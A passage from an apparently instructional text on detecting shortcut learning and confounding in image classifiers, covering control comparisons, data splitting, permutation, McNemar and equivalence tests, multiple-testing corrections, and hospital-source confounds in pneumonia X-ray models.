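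The split into halves needs to resemble the real comparison in structure. Suppose each patient's ten scans are all in the same half, and the researchers then divide the scans randomly into training and test sets. Nearly every patient will appear in both sets, so the classifier can recognise a patient's anatomy, learn which half that patient belongs to and score far above 50%, although the halves have the same origin. The comparison between hospitals A and B would have the same flaw, since most patients attend only one of them. The control would not have revealed this flaw if the researchers had assigned individual scans to the halves at random.

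#### Planted cues

A comparison may find no shortcut because it is too insensitive to detect one. To check, researchers can plant a cue that predicts the label in the training images, train a model on them and see whether the comparison detects the model's dependence on the cue. Ricker and colleagues' detectors, trained with compression as the planted cue, served this purpose because the researchers knew in advance which way the scores should shift.

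The planted cue shouldn't be much easier to detect than the suspected one. Juodelyte and colleagues found that networks relied less on noise when it was strong in one class and weak in the other than when only one class had it. A test that detects a bright tag may therefore miss a slight difference in noise. Planting the cue at several strengths helps estimate the weakest cue the test can detect.

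Their experiments also show that a model can seem robust in a conflict test because it has failed to learn. On the X-rays, 70% of which were negative, networks without pretraining mostly labelled everything negative, so their performance in the conflict test stayed steady however often the cue had appeared in training. On the CT scans, where the classes were equally common, performance dropped about as much for similar networks as for those pretrained on ImageNet. A steady score in a conflict test is evidence of robustness only if the model also does well on ordinary pictures.

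#### Images with no relevant content

Researchers can also repeat the analysis on material that contains no information about the intended feature, such as the blank corners and background pixels in earlier experiments. They can also use a measure such as colour similarity. Bowyer and colleagues describe KinFaceW-II, a dataset for deciding from two face pictures whether the people are parent and child. The two faces in each related pair came from the same photograph. Another team measured only how similar the colours of the two pictures were, without analysing the faces, and identified relatives better than several published algorithms.

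Because of that result, the team recommended that researchers stop using the dataset to study kinship. The result shows that colour predicts the label, although the published algorithms may have used something else. A score at chance is harder to interpret. Even if the hospital can't be predicted from blank corners, it may still be predictable from scanner noise in the middle of the picture or a logo at the bottom.

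### Splitting by person or by site

Keeping all the pictures of one person on the same side of the split prevents the leak in the same-source example. Badgeley et al. and Juodelyte et al. both did this. The New York patients had 2.6 X-rays each on average, so a random split by picture would have put many people in both the training and the test set. For photographs of objects, the unit to keep together might be the individual object or the photographic session.

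Splitting by person doesn't remove a confound between source and label. New patients at hospital A are still positive 80% of the time, so the source-only model still scores 80%. Holding out a whole site is a stricter test because the model can't have learned how often patients there are positive. The model can still match the new hospital's images to a source in its training data, as Bowyer and colleagues' classifier did with FERET faces when it sorted them into "criminal" and "non-criminal". With only two sites, holding out one leaves a single source for training, so external tests usually need more than two.

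### Deciding on the analysis in advance

These designs all involve choices that can change the result. Badgeley and colleagues could have matched on age and gender, found an AUC of 0.76 and reported that confounds hardly mattered. In the skin-marking experiment, a higher cut-off for the marked pictures would have reduced the false alarms and hidden much of the harm. Either choice might seem reasonable to someone who had already seen the results.

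Researchers can avoid this by writing down the main choices before they look at any test results. These include the sources, the reasons for excluding a picture, the matching variables, the unit of splitting, the cut-off and the result that would count as a failure. The skin-marking study is listed in the German Clinical Trials Register. Recording a plan in a register is common in medicine but less so in computer vision.

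Even with a written plan, people can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test set, which Bowyer and colleagues call data dredging. They recommend a sequestered evaluation, in which an organiser keeps the test pictures secret and limits how many times each team can submit a program. The organiser still has to include pictures from every source under each label, because a model could use the same shortcut to score well on a secret test set with the same confound.

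## Could the result be chance, and what does rejecting chance show?

A well-designed comparison can still give a misleading result by chance, because researchers test a model on a limited number of pictures. A classifier that guesses randomly between two labels on 100 pictures gets exactly 50 right only about 8% of the time. Statistical tests measure how likely chance alone would be to produce a result at least as good as the observed one.

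The null hypothesis is the precise statement that a test is designed to reject, such as "the classifier's answers are unrelated to the labels". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions are all true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they wrongly reject a true null hypothesis up to 5% of the time. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size is real. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

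*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these terms. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, the pictures may not be independent, or the researchers may have reported only the best of several results.

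Even when every other assumption holds, rejecting chance shows only that something in the pictures is related to the labels. That could be the object, the background or the JPEG compression, and the p-value does not indicate which.

### A binomial test on the patch study

If a classifier guesses among $K$ equally common labels, its number of correct answers on $n$ independent pictures follows a binomial distribution with mean $n/K$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)}$. The $z$-score is the observed number minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A classifier that is only guessing gets a $z$-score above 1.64 about 5% of the time.

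Model and Shamir did not report a significance test for their 20×20-pixel patches. For PASCAL, each random split had 12 test pictures in each of 19 classes, or 228 in all. Guessing would label 12 of them correctly on average, and the reported accuracy of 7.6% corresponds to about 17. Therefore

$$z = \frac{17.3 - 12}{\sqrt{228 \cdot \frac{1}{19} \cdot \frac{18}{19}}} = \frac{5.3}{3.4} \approx 1.6$$

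An exact calculation gives a 9.5% chance of guessing 17 or more correctly, so a typical split would not be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is roughly 4% to 11%, which includes the chance level of 5.3%. But a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the patches contain no information, because a split needs 19 correct answers to be significant, and a classifier with a true accuracy of 7.6% would get that many less than 40% of the time.

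On COIL-20, guessing would again get 12 of the 240 pictures right on average. The classifier got about 195 right, which is 54 standard deviations above that average. Chance can't explain this result, but the test doesn't show whether it comes from an artefact of the photography, the objects' real surfaces, or near-copies of the test pictures in the training set.

### Repeated splits are not new samples

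The published accuracies are averages over 20 random splits of the same pictures, so the 20 × 228 = 4,560 predictions for PASCAL are not independent. Treating them as independent would inflate $z$ from 1.6 to 7.1. For ImageNet, Model and Shamir had 72 pictures per class and put 60 in the training set and 12 in the test set. If they had as many for PASCAL, they tested each picture 3.3 times on average, and any two training sets shared about 50 of their 60 pictures per class.

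Averaging over splits reduces the chance variation from how the pictures were split, but not from which 72 pictures ended up in the collection. The evidence for PASCAL is therefore stronger than a single split would provide, but weaker than 4,560 independent predictions would provide. The cars-and-animals test across benchmarks has the same problem. Its standard error of about 4 percentage points was calculated as if the 160 predictions from 20 runs were independent, so the true standard error is probably larger.

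A brain-imaging paper, *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, describes 1,000 datasets in which accuracy was at chance. A binomial test that counted each of 15 test blocks once never rejected the null hypothesis, though it should have done so about 5% of the time. When the researchers tested each block ten times with different partners and counted every repetition, the test greatly overstated significance. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* advises against binomial tests for cross-validated accuracies altogether and suggests permutation tests instead.

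### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates what luck can do by running the analysis on shuffled labels:

1. Train and test the model with the real labels, and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the pictures. Each label stays as common as before but loses its link with the pictures.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels, including the training, and record the accuracy.
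4. Do this $m$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

The added ones count the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.001 if no shuffle matches the real accuracy and 0.03 if 29 do. Park and colleagues used 10,000 draws in their tests of cue reliability, so their smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001.

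This method can handle repeated splits. For PASCAL, Model and Shamir could average the accuracy over 20 splits for the real labels, then do the same for each shuffle of the labels. The overlap between splits would affect the real and shuffled averages alike. They would need to compute each patch's features only once, since these don't depend on the labels.

Retraining a large network 999 times often takes too much computation. Researchers can instead keep the trained model fixed and shuffle only the labels of the held-out pictures, which tests whether that model's predictions are related to the labels. With or without retraining, if all of a patient's scans have the same label, they must still share one label after the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffling breaks up the groups of similar scans with matching labels that exist in the real data.

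*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) examines this test and a second one with a different null hypothesis. The second test shuffles the values of each feature separately among examples of the same class. Each feature then predicts the label as well as before, but the features no longer vary together within a class. If accuracy is significantly better on the real data than on the shuffled data, the classifier is using relationships between features. A classifier could easily beat chance without using these relationships, for example by adding up separate pieces of evidence, as a BagNet does with patches. The test suits a list of measurements, such as colour and blur, better than raw pixels, because shuffling pixels separately would produce pictures unlike any the model might be given.

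### Shuffling within sources

In the earlier example, 80% of the scans from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B are positive, so a model that only recognises the hospital scores 80%. Shuffling all 2,000 labels makes about half the scans at each hospital positive, and the model's accuracy drops to about 50%. The p-value is then as small as the number of shuffles allows, even though the model uses no evidence of the disease.

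Researchers can instead shuffle the labels separately within each hospital. Every shuffle leaves 800 positive labels at A and 200 at B, so the source-only model scores exactly 80% each time. This equals its score on the real labels, so $b = m$ and $p = 1$. The null hypothesis is now that the predictions are unrelated to the labels *within each hospital*, which is true for this model.

The table gives the average accuracy after each kind of shuffling for the three models from the earlier example, with their predictions fixed.

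| Model uses | Real accuracy | All labels shuffled | Shuffled within hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Disease only | 89% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 89% | 50% | 70% |

Both models that use the disease easily pass the within-hospital test, so passing it shows that a model has learned something beyond the hospital, but not that it ignores the hospital. Retraining on the shuffled labels would raise the last column to about 80% for any network that can recognise the hospital, because the hospital would still predict those labels. The real accuracy of 89% would remain higher.

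*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes this procedure with retraining and tests it on simulated data. When the data contained only a confound, the classifier had an AUC of about 0.75, well above chance, but shuffling the labels within each level of the confound gave a p-value of 0.59. When the data also contained a real signal and the confound was stronger, the AUC was about 0.9 with labels shuffled this way and 0.98 with the real labels, and the p-value was below 0.0001.

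Researchers can control for several confounds at once by shuffling labels within each combination, such as young women or older men. They have to divide a continuous confound, such as age, into bands. If the bands are too wide, age can still predict the label within a band, and the model may appear to have learned more about the disease than it has.

The method also fails when each source has only one label. In the mugshot study, shuffling labels within each source would change nothing, so the p-value would be 1 whatever the network had learned.

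Chaibub Neto also proposes the average score after within-source shuffling as a measure of how much a model has learned from the confound. Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, object that many labels remain correct after such a shuffle. In the hospital example, 68% of scans keep their true label on average, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. With a 95/5 split, over 90% do. A model can therefore still learn the disease from the shuffled labels. In Ferrari and colleagues' simulation, the suspected confound had no distinguishable effect on the data, but the proposed measure rose steadily as the link between confound and label became stronger.

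The table shows the same problem, since the disease-only model scores 64% after within-hospital shuffling even though it ignores the hospital. The objection is convincing against the measure of confounding but less convincing against the test for a disease signal, because the labels that are still correct after shuffling raise the score the model must exceed and so make a real signal harder to detect. Ferrari and colleagues suggest measuring a confound by training models on data with different amounts of bias, then recording how much the AUC rises when the test data have the same bias and how much it falls when the bias is reversed.

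### Testing whether two sources differ

The same reasoning applies when the label is the source itself. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a test of whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution:

1. Label the examples from one set 0 and those from the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
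3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the binomial distribution expected from guessing.

If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With $n$ test examples, a true accuracy of $\frac{1}{2}+\epsilon$ and a significance level of $\alpha$, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \frac{1}{2}\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

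where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would give a significant result about 26% of the time with 100 test pictures, 72% with 500 and 94% with 1,000. Moving pictures from training to testing increases $n$ but may reduce $\epsilon$, because the classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on pictures of positive and negative facial expressions, with 201 test examples. Their neural network version detected the difference in 99.7% of runs. In a same-source control, where both sets contained the same mixture of expressions, it wrongly found a difference in 0.2% of runs.

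Two image sources, such as two hospitals or websites, are almost certain to differ in something, so the null hypothesis is usually false and a large enough test will reject it. With 10,000 test pictures, even an accuracy of 51% gives $z = 2$. The accuracy is more informative than the p-value because it indicates how large a difference the classifier found. Neither shows whether the difference lies in the subjects, the cameras or the file format.

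When the two sets differ in size, a classifier can exceed 50% accuracy by always naming the larger one. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) avoids this problem by testing the AUC, which is 0.5 for any classifier if the two distributions are the same, regardless of the sizes of the sets.

### Testing predictions for a confound

A model's predictions can be related to the hospital even if the model ignores it. The disease-only model labels 73% of A's scans positive and 27% of B's, because A's patients really are ill more often. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore tests whether the relation remains among patients with the same label. Let $\hat{y}$ be the prediction, $y$ the true label and $c$ the suspected confound. Spisak proposes two tests, whose null hypotheses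 use the symbol $\perp$ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given":

- The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis $\hat{y} \perp c \mid y$. Rejecting it means that predictions differ with the confound even among cases with the same true label.
- The full confounder test has the null hypothesis $\hat{y} \perp y \mid c$. Rejecting it means that the confound alone cannot explain how the predictions are related to the label.

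A small p-value in the partial test is therefore evidence that a model's predictions depend on the hospital, while a small p-value in the full test is evidence that they don't depend on the hospital alone. The disease-only model labels 89% of the positive scans correctly at each hospital, so the partial null hypothesis is true for that model. It is false for the model that uses both cues, which labels 95% of the positive scans correctly at A and 65% at B. The full test is similar to shuffling labels within hospitals, and only the source-only model should fail to get a small p-value.

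To run the partial test, which doesn't require retraining the model, Spisak first estimates how the confound depends on the label. A program then rearranges the confound's values many times while preserving this dependence. In the hospital example, A's name would still appear mostly with positive scans but would no longer be related to the model's mistakes. The p-value is the share of rearrangements in which the confound explains the predictions at least as well as it does in the real data.

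Spisak applied the test to models that predicted autism from the brain connectivity of 866 people scanned at many centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in predictions (p < 0.0001). Spisak then corrected the data in two ways before training. Confound regression left no detectable bias, but COMBAT, a method for removing differences between batches of data, left a significant bias (p = 0.009). The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with either correction, so it could not have been used to tell which one had removed the detectable bias.

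In simulations with 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a confound that explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. In 75% to 98% of runs with 100 cases, it detected one that explained about 12%. It kept false positives at the intended rate except when the data were extremely far from a normal distribution. Some such limit is unavoidable because, by a theorem Spisak cites, no test of this kind can both control false positives for every possible distribution and have useful power.

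A significant result in the partial test does not prove that the model uses the confound. A difference in severity between the two hospitals' patients can also produce a significant result, as it can in a crossed comparison. The test also covers only recorded confounds, as matching does.

Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended these methods to images in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*. They used a neural network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, then tested whether those numbers were related to another variable after accounting for the confounds. They applied the method to brain scans to check whether a set of confounds was sufficient. Unlike Spisak's test, which examines a model's predictions, this one examines the content of the images.

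### Paired pictures

When researchers test a model on the same pictures with and without a cue, most pairs usually give the same result twice. Only the discordant pairs, in which the model is right on one version and wrong on the other, reveal a change in accuracy. If $b$ pairs are right only with the cue and $c$ only without it, McNemar's test uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

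The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that the model is equally accurate on both versions. If so, the discordant pairs, where the model gets only one version right, should be split about evenly between the two versions. A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model classifies 340 of 400 pictures correctly with the cue and 320 without it. If it is right on 30 pictures only with the cue and on 10 only without it, the statistic is $20^2/40 = 10$, and the p-value is 0.0016. A test that treated the two sets as unrelated pictures would give a p-value of about 0.06, because it would include noise from differences in difficulty between pictures, which pairing removes.

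In the skin-marking study, ink raised the number of false alarms on 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. The totals don't include the number of discordant pairs, but we can use them to bound the statistic. If all 17 original false alarms persisted, 41 pairs changed, all in the same direction, and the statistic is 41. If all 17 disappeared and 58 new ones arose, the statistic is $41^2/75 \approx 22$. The result is highly significant either way. For melanomas, ink changed the result for only one of 23, giving a statistic of 1, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

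The formula is an approximation, and the choice of which version of the test to use matters when there are few discordant pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which seven children changed in one direction and one in the other. The standard formula gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact binomial version gives 0.070. They also compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with a true null hypothesis. The exact version rejected it 2.0% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%, and so loses power. The standard formula's rejection rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

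Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it gives p = 0.039 for the children. McNemar's test can also compare two models on the same pictures, and *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, includes this use.

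### Pictures, people and training runs

All these tests need to count the right thing. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans of 100 patients, ten each, and a model scores 80%. If the scans were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. But a model that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread others. With $k$ scans per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between results for the same patient, the standard error grows by a factor of

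$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, it rises to 3.0 points. If all ten scans always give the same result, it is 4 points, as if there were only 100 scans.

Researchers can account for this by resampling patients instead of scans, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw 100 patients at random, allowing repeats, and include all the scans of each patient drawn. They recalculate the accuracy, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. To generalise to new hospitals, they should resample hospitals. But with only two, half of the resamples would contain the same hospital twice, so the interval would be almost meaningless however many scans each hospital provided.

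The unit of resampling can also be the model. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with seven fixed representations, Park and colleagues estimated that accuracy on conflict pictures fell by 0.187 for each one-unit increase in cue reliability. The 95% interval for this slope was −0.216 to −0.155, and it widened to −0.230 to −0.134 when they resampled whole models. The conclusion did not change, but the first interval had understated how much the effect varies between models.

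*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares which image regions different models rely on, and calculates p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. Neighbouring regions often behave alike, so shuffling them separately could make the p-values too small. The paper also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole images, which avoids treating regions of one picture as separate evidence about new pictures.

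Results also vary with a network's random starting weights and the order of its training pictures. Testing one network on a million pictures can show that this network depends on a cue, but it takes several training runs to show that training on the same data usually produces such a network. Suppose that removing a cue lowers accuracy by 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12 points in five runs. The average is 6 points, and the 95% interval, calculated from the variation between runs, is 1.3 to 10.7 points.

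Five runs are also few for a permutation test. If the cue has no effect, each run's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of signs. Even if all five differences have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test needs at least six runs to get below 0.05.

### Testing many cues

Researchers who look for shortcuts often test many cues. If they test 20 cues at the 5% level and none has an effect, they should expect one false positive on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 cues would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. A permutation test would then need at least 399 shuffles, because with fewer the p-value can't get that low.

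Two other methods detect more of the real effects by ranking the p-values by size and setting a different limit for each. The table applies all three methods to invented results for five cues.

| Cue | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Blur | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| JPEG quality | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
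| Brightness | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Watermark | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction accepts only background colour. Holm's method checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its limit, so it accepts three cues. Both methods keep the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that cue and every cue with a smaller p-value, which gives four here. It controls the expected share of false findings among the accepted cues, which suits a search for cues to investigate further. Holm's method is safer for a final claim about a particular cue.

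Corrections for multiple tests can be too strict when the results are strongly related. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis* reports many accuracies for overlapping sets of features, such as the top 10 and the top 20. It suggests a single permutation test for a whole table of results, although running enough shuffles for every condition required too much computation. In each round of such a test, researchers shuffle the labels, recalculate every score and record the highest. A real score is significant if it is higher than nearly all of these recorded scores. This accounts for the overlap because the shuffled scores are related to one another in the same way as the real ones.

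The correction has to include every cue the researchers tried, not only those they report. If they search for the patch or frequency band that best predicts the label, they should test it on new pictures, because its success on the pictures used for the search is partly luck.

### When no effect is found

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a model ignores a cue. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a large p-value often means only that the data are compatible with many hypotheses, including that the effect is large. The table gives three invented results for a model tested with and without a cue, each with 10% of pairs discordant.

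| Pairs | Right only with cue | Right only without cue | Benefit of cue | p-value | 90% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 points | 0.53 | −3.2 to 7.2 |
| 4,000 | 210 | 190 | 0.5 points | 0.32 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 1,080 | 920 | 0.8 points | 0.0003 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but the one with 100 pairs leaves open a benefit of 7 points from the cue, while the one with 4,000 makes a benefit above 1.3 points unlikely. The result with 20,000 pairs is highly significant, but the benefit is too small to matter for many purposes. Confidence intervals show these differences. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain the intervals are.

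To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 2 percentage points. They then test two null hypotheses, that the cue raises accuracy by at least 2 points and that it lowers accuracy by at least 2 points. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 2 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. The models with 4,000 and 20,000 pairs pass, and the one with 100 pairs does not.

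If a share $d$ of $n$ pairs is discordant and the observed effect is exactly zero, the 90% interval extends $1.645\sqrt{d/n}$ in each direction. With 10% discordant pairs and a margin of 2 points, the test therefore needs

$$n \geq 0.10 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 680$$

pairs. That is the bare minimum, because any observed difference from zero pushes one end of the interval past the margin. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the test needs about 2,140 pairs. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples both numbers. The pairs also have to be independent, so 680 pairs from 50 patients would not be enough if results for the same patient are correlated.

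The margin should depend on what the model is for, and researchers should set it before seeing the results. A difference of 2 points may not matter in a photo album but could matter a lot in cancer screening. For a rare class or a small hospital, there will often be too little data to pass the test with any reasonable margin, and researchers should then report that the effect remains unknown.

Passing an equivalence test on accuracy also doesn't prove that the model ignores the cue. In the example with 4,000 pairs, removing the cue turned 210 right answers into wrong ones and 190 wrong answers into right ones. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, but the edit changed whether the model was right in a tenth of the pictures. Researchers should therefore report how many answers changed, as well as the change in accuracy, and compare that number with the number for a control edit.

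## Which further checks show what the model relied on?

If a model performs worse after researchers remove a cue, it may have relied on the cue, or the edited pictures may look unlike anything in its training data. A significance test can't separate these explanations. Researchers can learn more by retraining the model without the cue, varying how well the cue predicts the label, testing the model at new sites, or examining which parts of a picture influence the output.

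### Removing the cue before or after training

Removing a cue from only the test pictures measures how much a trained model depends on it. Removing it from the training pictures too, and training a new model on them, tests whether a model can learn the task without it. A trained model may depend heavily on a cue even if a new model can do well without it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, report results for both kinds of removal. They trained networks to distinguish dogs from cats using 4,800 photographs of each. In the confounded version of the data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and the third version had no watermarks. The table shows the average AUC for each combination of training and test pictures.

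| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Removing the watermark from the test pictures lowered the confounded networks' AUC from 0.923 to 0.863. Networks trained without watermarks reached 0.898 on the same clean pictures. The watermark was therefore unnecessary, and training with it had left the confounded networks worse at recognising the animals.

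The confounded networks did even worse on the balanced test, with an AUC of 0.790. AUC depends only on how the pictures are ranked. If no picture has a watermark, every picture's "dog" score drops, which may leave the ranking mostly intact. If watermarks are spread evenly over both classes, marked cats can outrank unmarked dogs. Removing a cue from every picture can therefore hide part of a model's dependence on it. A better test may be to leave the cue in some pictures but break its link with the label.

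Clean pictures were familiar to the confounded networks, since half of their training pictures had no watermark. An unfamiliar edit can lower AUC even when there is no shortcut to disrupt, as the bottom row of the table shows. The networks in that row had never seen the watermark, so they could not have learned it as a shortcut, yet their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test pictures had one. Someone who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that these networks relied on the watermark.

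Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but it produces a different model. That model may do well because it switched to another shortcut, or badly because the removed cue was part of the intended feature. The edit can also add information, as when a blacked-out object leaves its outline visible.

### Testing the cue alone and at several strengths

Researchers can also keep the cue and discard everything else. In the confounded cat and dog pictures, a rule based only on the watermark ranks a random dog above a random cat in 64% of pairs and ties them in 32%. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

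*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies this idea to COVID-19 chest X-ray datasets. It uses "shortcut detectives", models that each test for a particular cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, its cue predicts the label. The detectives found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain cues that no detective tested for.

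A cue can predict the label without affecting a model's decisions. One way to test this is to vary how strongly the cue is linked to the label in the training data. As Juodelyte and colleagues added their artificial cues to a larger share of the positive training X-rays, AUC rose on test images with the same link and fell on those where the link was reversed.

This pattern is good evidence of a shortcut, especially if accuracy is also above chance with the cue alone and altering the cue lowers accuracy more than a control edit does. Damage from editing can't easily explain the falling score on the reversed pictures, because those pictures stay the same and only the training changes.

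### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

An external test uses pictures from a source that contributed nothing to training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana and from held-out NIH and Mount Sinai patients.

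For comparison, they tested a rule that ignored the picture and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. The table shows the AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

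The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test set and 0.815 in Indiana. The combined score is the unusual one, because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH data alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai data alone. The drop in Indiana therefore doesn't show that the network failed at the new site.

In the combined test set, over 90% of the positive cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative cases came from the NIH. A model that only recognised the hospital could therefore rank the positive case higher in roughly three quarters of the pairs that AUC compares.

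The network trained on both sources had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for that AUC was therefore wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, and included the AUC of the network trained on Mount Sinai alone.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.59% of Indiana X-rays. They then divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions. On average, 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence, so covering the marker in the corner would not have hidden the source.

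#### Varying the difference between hospitals

To test whether this information affected pneumonia predictions, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column in the table can be calculated from the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals.

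| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. On X-rays from Indiana, networks trained on the unbalanced sets scored lower than those trained on the balanced set. The improvement at the original hospitals is strong evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. The lower Indiana scores are weaker evidence, partly because they rest on only 39 cases. Nearly all the positive training cases in the extreme sets also came from one hospital, and this lack of variety could itself have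 made the networks worse elsewhere.

Training and testing at a single hospital may not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% among the emergency department X-rays. The researchers discovered only later that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

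Microscope slides of tissue also differ between medical centres. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that pathology models can rely on information about where a slide came from. Showing that a model can identify the centre would establish only that it encodes this information. To show that its diagnoses depend on the centre, researchers would need to vary the link between centre and diagnosis, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals.

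### Other reasons for a drop at a new site

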